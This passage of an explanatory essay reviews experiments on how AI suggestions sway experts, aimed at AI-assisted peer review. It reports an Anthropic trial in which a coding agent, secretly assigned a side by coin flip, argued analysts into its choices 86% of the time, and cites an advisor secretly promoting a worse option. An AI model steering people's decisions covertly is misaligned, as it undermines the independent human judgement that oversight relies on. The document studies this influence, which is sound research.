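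The weight is undefined for paper B because the suggestion equals the first rating, so the formula divides by zero. When the suggestion and first rating are one point apart on a whole-number scale, a reviewer who stays between them can only get a weight of 0 or 1, and a one-point slip looks like total deference. The weight can also be negative. It is −0.33 for paper E because the reviewer thought less of the paper after reading the model's case for a 7.

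Researchers deal with these cases in different ways, and the choice can change the conclusion. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants received advice from an "enterprise" AI, a "personal" AI or a human expert. One analysis left out small gaps, clipped every weight to between 0 and 1, and averaged within each participant and then across participants. This gave a weight of 0.38 for the enterprise AI and 0.41 and 0.44 for the other two. Another analysis fitted a single weight to all the rounds together, which gave 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for each of the others. The intervals around the pooled figures overlap heavily, so the advisors may not differ, but someone who saw only one analysis could easily report a ranking.

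The pooled method gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose a reviewer ignores a suggestion one point away and moves four points towards a suggestion five points away. The two weights are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4, while a pooled least-squares fit gives 20/26, or 0.77. Large gaps matter more to a conference, because a one-point disagreement seldom affects a decision.

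An average also doesn't show how many people changed their answers, so *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* separately measures whether participants changed their answers and how far those who did moved. Participants changed their answers more often after advice from an AI than after advice from a person on three of four tasks, and less often on the fourth, recognising sarcasm. A list of individual weights would show whether a few ICLR reviewers copied the model or all of them moved slightly towards it, which the ratings don't show.

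### Why accepted, edited and ignored suggestions are not comparable groups

Sorting the logged reviews by what the reviewer did and comparing the groups' quality usually gives the wrong answer, because reviewers do not accept or edit suggestions at random.

Reviewers may accept suggestions on easy papers and edit them on hard ones, which can make editing look harmful even when it helps. Suppose reviewers accept the suggestion on 60 easy papers, where the model is right 54 times, and edit it on 40 hard papers, where the model is right 20 times and the edited verdict is right 26 times. Editing raises the total number of correct verdicts from 74 to 80, yet accepted suggestions are right 90% of the time and edited ones only 65%. A conference that compared only those two percentages might tell its reviewers to leave the model's verdict alone.

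People who rely heavily on AI also differ from those who rely on it less. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often limited their delegation, finishing less of the test so they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output. Comparing heavy and light delegators therefore partly compares novices and experts, so we can't safely conclude that a novice who delegated less would produce fewer invalid solutions. Time pressure can distort such comparisons too, because a reviewer with an hour left before the deadline is likely to accept the AI's draft, but would probably have written a poor review without it.

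Statistical methods can adjust for reviewer experience or subject area if the log includes them, but they can't do much about how difficult a paper seemed to the reviewer.

Randomisation can make the groups being compared similar, but it matters what is randomised. ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models, but many used them anyway. An alternative is to give every reviewer a suggestion and randomise its content, so that easy papers, experts and people in a hurry are equally common in each group.

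Randomizing the suggestion also makes it possible to estimate the weight of advice when reviewers gave no rating before seeing it. Suppose reviewers of a borderline paper see a suggested rating of either 5 or 7, chosen at random, and their final ratings average 5.3 and 6.1 respectively. The 2-point difference in suggestions produced a 0.8-point difference in final ratings, so the average weight of advice is 0.4. It would be unfair for a conference to show reviewers of live submissions ratings it believed to be wrong, but it could run the experiment on past papers, or use two ratings that the model gives on different runs.

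### A coin flip behind the agent's opinion

Anthropic published a trial of this design, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, on 27 October 2026. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (using statistics to work out what causes what) to analyse data with the coding agent Claude Code. Like reviewers, the analysts had to make judgement calls and put their names to a recommendation, though the study wasn't about peer review.

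The client was a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. Its board was deciding whether to extend or end the service, and would extend it if the service raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity, so each analyst had to choose a definition and make three other choices about method. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change whether it met the board's threshold.

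A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had instructions to raise its option at the right moment and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence was clearly against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip or the instructions. The table takes the options from Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) and the results from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

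| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Comparison | Change over time (difference-in-differences), or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the whole membership | 81% |

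Overall, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence the figure would be about 50%, because a coin had picked the option. The effect is larger than the 36-point gap suggests. Let *p* be the share who choose option A when the agent favours A, and *r* the share who choose A when it favours B. With a fair coin, the share who follow the agent is

(*p* + 1 − *r*)/2,

so *p* − *r*, the effect of the agent's opinion, is 2 × 0.86 − 1, or 72 percentage points. This is the figure that Herdağdelen and colleagues report, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. If nobody chose an option merely to spite the agent, then 72% of the decisions would have gone whichever way the coin fell. Analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those matched the coin by luck.

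Many analysts probably had no opinion to abandon. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, says the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a side on 77% of the decisions. The 38 cases in which an analyst had already stated a preference are more informative for peer review. When the agent disagreed, 60% switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 percentage points. 新智元 describes one analyst who read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote out a plan. The agent argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

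The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extension, compared with 36% when it favoured closure. The estimated effect was 17 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), but with only about 25 analysts in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Most analysts also had an estimate above or below the board's threshold by then, which left less to decide. But that estimate depended on their earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. A log that recorded only whether the analyst accepted the agent's final recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence. A similar log could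 miss a model's influence on a reviewer who rejects its rating but has already accepted its judgement that a missing baseline is a minor matter.

### What the analysts said afterwards

Asking people how much a suggestion influenced them may understate its influence. After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option, without being able to look back at the conversation. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

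They weren't necessarily lying or confused. They remembered most of their choices correctly, and they were asked why the option was better, which "the agent suggested it" doesn't really answer. Some would have thought of the same arguments alone, and someone persuaded by a good argument can fairly call the conclusion their own. Still, Turner is right that asking people how far they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Confidence ratings would have been no better guide. Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices of method rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who departed from it at least once at 73. People can also miss plainly bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which most participants called an advisor helpful although it was secretly promoting a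 worse option.

This is discouraging for conferences that ask reviewers to declare their use of AI, because a reviewer could honestly say the judgement was their own even if the model had supplied most of it.

### Influence is not error

Both options in every decision were defensible, so no analyst made a mistake by following the agent, and measures based on right and wrong suggestions cannot be calculated here. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and it may be sensible to take a competent colleague's advice on a close call, particularly in an unfamiliar field. The 86% therefore does not estimate how often a reviewer would accept a 6 for a paper that deserves a 3.

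Other features of the trial limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. The researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side, used only one task with synthetic data, and registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

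Ordinary use could be worse than the trial in one respect, because the agent would push everyone the same way. In the trial, coin flips made it push people in both directions. KIberblick reports that when the researchers assigned the agent no opinions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many judgements in peer review are close calls of this kind, such as whether an original idea makes up for thin experiments. If three reviewers of a paper consult the same model, an area chair may mistake their agreement for three independent opinions, and checking the reviews for errors would not reveal the problem.

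The trial also included 11 analysts who worked without the agent. Blind graders found serious flaws of method or coding in 6 of their 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap in errors, even with groups this small, though the true error rate for people like these 11 could be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. The bigger weakness is that these analysts chose to work without AI instead of being randomly assigned to do so. They may have been less used to current tools, or differed in skill or in how much effort they meant to put in. Comparisons between reviewers who accept suggestions and reviewers who ignore them have the same problem, because those reviewers also choose their own group.

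The agent still plausibly prevented many errors, since coding is what it does best. If so, the analysts became more accurate on the parts of the task that had right answers, but gave up most of the decisions that had no right answer. The published comparison has no error rate for the agent working alone, so it is unknown whether the analysts added anything to its work.

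## Which wrong suggestions reviewers correct and which they let pass

In Anthropic's trial both options were defensible, so analysts who followed the agent made no mistake. Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes requires planted errors, which are suggestions that experimenters deliberately make wrong.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. Teachers were randomly assigned to a harsh version, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, or a lenient version, where one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI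 grading system. The teachers then entered their own mark.

The outcome was the grading fairness gap, the distance in either direction between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

A teacher who accepts the 5 has a gap of 3 in both versions, while a teacher who gives the strong exercise a 7 has a gap of 1.

| Version | Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
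|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 5 | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. The gap was 0.20 (14%) larger in the plain averages and 0.30 (22%) larger after adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and personal characteristics. Most accounts quote the adjusted figure.

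When the mark was too lenient, the label had no significant effect. The interval includes effects of 0.30 in either direction, so this result alone does not show that teachers treat the two sources alike. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

Some reports of the experiment lose this distinction. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* says that people are less likely to correct mistakes they attribute to AI, and leaves out the lenient version. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* gets both versions right but says that the AI label made teachers much less likely to correct a harsh mark. The fairness gap measures how far marks were from the fair one, so it cannot show how many teachers made a correction. An extra 0.30 points could mean that one teacher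 in ten left the 5 alone instead of changing it to an 8, or that every teacher raised the mark by 0.30 points less.

### What the teachers thought of the AI

After entering a mark, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, fairness, intent and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasons. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it was competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for 0.218 of the 0.300-point effect, or 73%, and perceived responsibility accounts for 47%. The news site Silicon Canals explains that these shares add up to more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately.

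This explanation conflicts with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions. The 0.218 is the AI label's effect on perceived ability multiplied by perceived ability's effect on the gap. If the label lowered perceived ability, the product can be positive only if teachers corrected the grader more when they thought it more able, which is the opposite of the explanation. The paper's discussion of the 0.218 says instead that the AI label went with higher perceived ability, but that and the lower ratings can't both be true of the same simple comparison.

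Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, repeats the contradiction, saying that teachers saw the harsh AI as highly able but also quoting Megalokonomou as saying that they rated AI as less competent than a colleague. The paper better supports the claim that the AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller when its mark was harsh. Teachers may have seen strictness as a sign of competence. But they gave these ratings after marking the work, and, as Silicon Canals points out, someone who has just let a mark stand has a reason to think well of whoever gave it.

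The account is more consistent for lenient marks. Teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague on every quality, and lower ratings went with smaller gaps. But the AI label had no clear overall effect on their marks.

The label's effect on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It was small and not significant in the corresponding comparison groups. Monash University presents this as showing who is least likely to challenge an AI, but the margins of error for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution.

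### Bad information or too much trust?

Physicians also do worse when a model's advice contains planted errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

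| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the unadjusted loss of 11.6 points on the reasoning score would be about 23 points on the flawed cases, and the physicians would have averaged about 62% on them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

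Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but the trial may only show the effect of bad information. A physician who receives a wrong laboratory result may well reach a wrong diagnosis, and nobody would blame that on excessive trust in machines. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers have to show that the physicians could have caught the errors and checked less than they should have.

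The trial's design leaves it open to this objection. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), planned two groups, both of which received advice, and treated a larger difference between their scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. If physicians working without advice would also have scored 62% on the flawed cases, then the wrong advice did no harm, and the whole difference comes from good advice helping the other group. The trial also had no group that received the same errors from a human consultant.

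The teacher experiment has that comparison. The exercise, the list of right answers and the wrong mark were identical under both labels, so bad information cannot explain the extra 0.30 points on harsh marks. Something about the AI label made the teachers correct less. The teachers could also work out the fair mark from the list on the screen, since four right answers out of five is 8 out of 10.

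This only partly answers the objection. Most of the gap on harsh marks (1.38 of 1.58 points) also appeared when the mark came from a colleague, and on lenient marks the AI label added no measurable effect. If physicians behave like these teachers, a mistaken human consultant would have caused most of the damage that Qazi and colleagues found. That assumption is doubtful, because the physicians had a harder task and ChatGPT gave them a reasoned recommendation, whereas the teachers saw only a number.

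It is also unclear how much of the teachers' gap, if any, came from the suggestion, since Goulas and colleagues did not test teachers without one. Some teachers may have hurried, as the median survey took 7.2 minutes. Others may think marks should reflect more than the number of right answers, and several mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances in their comments. A general tendency to be kind would have moved teachers closer to the fair mark on the strong exercise and further from it on the weak one, which may be why the gaps were larger in the lenient version.

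The dispute matters to a conference mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. The teacher experiment suggests that warning reviewers about AI, or hiding where a suggestion came from, would remove a small part of the problem, because reviewers would still stay too close to whatever number they were given. Those measures might be enough if reviewers trusted suggestions only because a machine had made them.

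### Errors that take knowledge to catch

Expertise makes wrong suggestions less damaging, at least in radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

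| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, so testing them only on those cases would have hidden the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong on more than half of the mammograms.

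In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of error within one task. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, copying mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

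Participants caught 82% of errors in which the figure was misspelt or invented, for example with two digits confused, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They could spot both kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

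The 31% seems to be due less to automation bias than to participants not understanding the rules on the difficult tables. One of the correct suggestions was a figure for BlackBerry, and to see that it was right, participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% accepted the figure, even though anyone who trusted the AI blindly would have accepted it.

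Peer reviewers know far more about their subject than these participants knew about emissions accounting, but the same division probably applies to them. A reviewer can catch a misquoted accuracy figure by checking the paper's table. But the reviewer needs to know how well a rival method normally works to notice that a model has praised an experiment in which that method was badly tuned. Errors of the second kind do more to make a weak paper look strong.

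### Sceptics, enthusiasts and the effort of correcting

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes in a survey a week before the task, but had data for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants. Attitudes also can't be assigned at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways.

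The teachers were wary of AI but still deferred to its harsh marks. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. Even in a group that is wary on average and defers too much, the more enthusiastic members can defer the most. The larger effect among teachers who were confident with technology fits that pattern, if it is real.

A conference should still hesitate before recruiting sceptics to check its model. Four of the seven scored suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which favours people who reject freely. Someone who rejected all seven would have been right 57% of the time. Suppose a sceptic rejects 65% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 55% and 25%. At this experiment's error rate, the sceptic would be right 67% of the time and the enthusiast 64%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the sceptic would be right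 69.5% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. The sceptic would do better only if more than a third of the suggestions were wrong.

The design of a review form can also change how often people correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues required a random half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, presumably because rejecting took more work, and they missed more errors. Beck and colleagues stress this drawback, but the participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Many review forms also make rejecting more work than accepting, since a reviewer who changes a drafted rating has to rewrite the reasons for it.

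Neither offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% nor starting with three obviously wrong suggestions instead of three right ones clearly improved accuracy. Seeing the early errors apparently did not make people more wary for the rest of the task. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so timing alone would not have identified the errors they were struggling with.

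### Correcting errors in one direction only

If reviewers correct some kinds of error more readily than others, the average score can improve while the ranking does not. In this invented example, a model scores two ordinary papers slightly too high and an excellent one much too low. Each reviewer corrects errors perfectly, but only in the direction shown.

| Scores | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Average | Pairs in the right order |
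|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Model's suggestions | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Reviewer corrects generous scores only | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.3 | 1 of 3 |
| Reviewer corrects harsh scores only | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.7 | 3 of 3 |
| Reviewer corrects both | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 of 3 |

The reviewer who corrects generous scores fixes two of the three errors, giving both overrated papers the scores they deserve. But the ranking is no better than before, with the best paper still last, and the average score is further from the true average. The reviewer who corrects harsh scores fixes only the error that put the papers in the wrong order.

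A reviewer who corrects every error in one direction never reverses a correct ranking. If the reviewer lowers every generous score to the reference score and leaves the rest, the final score is the lower of the model's score and the reference score. A better paper that also had the higher suggested score is higher on both, so its final score is higher too. The ranking can reverse if the reviewer catches only some of the generous scores, or if different reviewers correct in different directions.

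When a model gives every paper a 6, the part of the ranking a reviewer restores depends on whether they correct scores that are too high or too low. If five papers deserve 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, a reviewer who corrects only the scores that are too high ends with 2, 4, 5, 6 and 6, which is good enough to reject the weak papers but not to pick the best one. A reviewer who corrects only the scores that are too low ends with 6, 6, 6, 6 and 8, which identifies the best paper but leaves the other four tied. Cardiff University found that language models made both kinds of error, lowering the marks of high-scoring essays and raising those of low-scoring ones.

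The teacher experiment shows what this can look like with real reviewers, because the strong and weak exercises carried the same 5. The suggestions therefore contained no information about quality, and any difference in the final marks came from the teachers. If no teacher overshot the fair mark, the average gaps imply these average marks:

| Source of the 5 | Strong exercise | Weak exercise | Difference | Midpoint |
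|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 6.62 | 3.93 | 2.69 | 5.27 |
| AI | 6.42 | 3.81 | 2.60 | 5.11 |

The fair marks differ by 6 points, so under the AI label the teachers restored about 43% of the difference, or more if some of them overshot. They marked both exercises slightly lower than under the colleague label, which lowered the midpoint by 0.16 but barely changed the difference between strong and weak work. The AI label therefore disadvantaged students with good answers but, as far as these averages show, hardly affected how well the teachers told good work from bad. The much larger loss, of more than 3 of the 6 points, occurred under both labels.

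## Deciding when and in what form reviewers see the model's opinion

Relabelling a suggestion changed the Greek teachers' marks only a little. A conference can also decide when reviewers see the model's opinion and how much of it they see.

Reviewers who see the model's opinion before rating a paper can use it to choose what to read closely, which saves time, but it may anchor their ratings. If they rate the paper first, the conference gets at least one independent judgement. This adds a minute for a reviewer who would have read the paper anyway, but hours for one who would have relied on the model's summary. Alternatively, the reviewer can write a full review and the model can then comment on the draft. This saves no reading time and adds a round of revision, but the model can help without suggesting a rating.

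The model's opinion can also take several forms. A score takes a second to read but gives the reviewer nothing to check. An explanation takes longer and gives the reviewer claims to check, but it may also persuade them of something false. The model could instead supply evidence without a verdict. For the weak paper whose authors compared their method with a badly tuned rival, it might quote the appendix line that lists the rival's settings and cite an earlier paper in which the rival did much better. The reviewer would still have to decide how this should affect the rating.

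Seeing the model's opinion can save time even when it does not improve accuracy. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds without AI and later with it. Their AUC did not improve significantly with AI, but they read faster and more consistently. Practice may explain some of the time saved, because the unassisted readings came first. Most of the cardiologists' errors involved one form of the disease, and these errors persisted even when the AI pointed to the right diagnosis.

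### Judging first while the AI gets worse

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a popular remedy for anchoring. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps when an AI starts to fail. They recruited 48 German-speaking physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but edited its recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten sounds, 60% for the second ten, 50% for the third and none for the fourth.

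Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each sound. The other half classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, where every AI recommendation was wrong, the physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. There were only two possible answers, so being right meant disagreeing with the AI. Those who judged first therefore ended up agreeing with it on 48% of the sounds, and the others on 35%.

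The 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is better evidence against a large benefit, since a benefit above about 2 points would be surprising. Over all four blocks the two groups did about equally well (*p* = 0.72), so the physicians who judged first probably did slightly better in the earlier blocks.

The physicians' first answers, given before they saw the AI's opinion, showed no significant loss of accuracy as the AI got worse. But from the second block on, their final answers were on average less accurate than their first ones, so judging first did not protect the final answers.

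The physicians had little reason to stick to their first answers. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree about a sound, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89,

so switching is sensible. If the AI is really right only 60% of the time, the chance is 33%, but the physician cannot easily find this out. They would disagree with the better AI on about 3 sounds in 10 and with the worse one on about 4.5, and nobody tells them who was right. After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, as if many had blamed themselves for the growing disagreement.

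The last block was also an unusual test. Few real systems are wrong every time, and Schlicker and colleagues had paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from the effect of the AI's errors.

Other research suggests that order does matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Deference was particularly strong among physicians who saw a language model's explanation first. The AI in the heart-sound study said only "normal" or "abnormal", so it gave physicians no argument that could influence how they listened. Models used in peer review usually do give arguments,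 so the Columbia result is more relevant here. But more deference lowers accuracy only if the model is wrong often enough.

A conference that has reviewers rate a paper before they see the model's review should ideally keep the first rating alongside the final one. If a reviewer moves from a 3 to a 5 after reading the model's review, the independent judgement stays on record, even if the reviewer gave it up too easily. The area chair can then ask what changed the reviewer's mind.

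### Telling reviewers which suggestions to doubt

A randomised trial of a different remedy had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score with a red, amber or green light. The score averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

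Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In Qazi and colleagues' similar trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. If the errors in the new trial had about the same effect, the cues prevented roughly half of the drop.

The two remedies probably had different results because the traffic light gave physicians new information and judging first did not. A red light shows which recommendation needs checking. The physicians in the heart-sound study knew only that the AI was supposed to be 96% accurate, which was a reason to doubt themselves. They also couldn't compare the AI's reasoning with the patient's symptoms, as a physician can with a written diagnosis, because the single word "abnormal" came with no reasoning.

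The physicians could have achieved this gain without exercising better judgement, just by ignoring every recommendation with a red light. In that case, the three extra models did the checking. This wouldn't matter to a hospital concerned only with the diagnosis, but it would matter to a conference that wants to know what its reviewers add. The trial also can't show which cue worked, because the physicians saw both together.

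A traffic light might do less for peer review, because language models tend to agree with one another more than with people, as OpRaise found with essays. If four models all give a weak paper a 6, their agreement will turn the light green, and the reviewer will have one more reason to accept the score. A conference should first test whether the light turns red on papers that the main model overrates.

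### Showing evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, compares forms of AI help in unusual detail. The researchers had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The AI broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

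The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the majority verdict. Using the majority verdict on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement is small because the 280 sentences are only 14.6% of the total, and 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) is about 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the improvement on new ones might be slightly smaller.

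That combination did not require people to see the AI's opinion. Jain and colleagues next tested nine ways of showing people some of the AI's work, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and compared them with a group that had no help. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for some of the displays.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
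|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | About the same as no help | About the same as no help |

Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, and overall it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Only showing search results with quotations did, raising accuracy to 73.3%, because these helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A search can turn up something useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong.

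People who saw only the AI's verdict and a confidence score also did worse than people without help on sentences the AI got wrong, even though its confidence was labelled low or medium for many of them. Those who saw only the verdict did slightly worse too, but that difference could be chance.

Whether a display improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share *a* of the items, the overall change is

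*a* × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − *a*) × (loss when it is wrong).

The AI is right on 60.5% of these sentences (*a* = 0.605), so a loss of about 23 points when it is wrong would cancel the 15-point gain from showing its reasoning and verdict when it is right. If the AI were right on 90% of items, no possible loss could cancel that gain. Showing the verdict can therefore look very good in a test with an accurate AI. But an AI that accurate may not need a human reviewer, and on the full set of sentences, even people with help did no better than the AI alone.

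Jain and colleagues then collected more judgements from people who saw the search results and quotations. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, and combining these verdicts with the AI's on the other sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this rise, because many participants had judged similar sentences in earlier rounds. In a later round, people were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then, showing evidence made no significant difference, and the full display with the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

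Conference reviewers probably resemble the practised participants more than the beginners. If so, evidence would help them less than the results on the 280 sentences suggest, and seeing verdicts could still make their judgments worse. Their task is also harder to support with evidence. A web search can often settle whether a sentence is accurate, but reviewers must judge questions that no quotation can settle, such as whether an idea is original enough to make up for thin experiments.

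A model that quotes only from a paper's successful experiments would push the reviewer towards a high rating, even without mentioning one. A reviewer who has already read the paper also learns little from seeing parts of it again. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports on research at MIT in which people mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. A model that looks outside the paper, for example at how the rival method performed elsewhere, is more likely to tell the reviewer something new.

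### Adding an explanation

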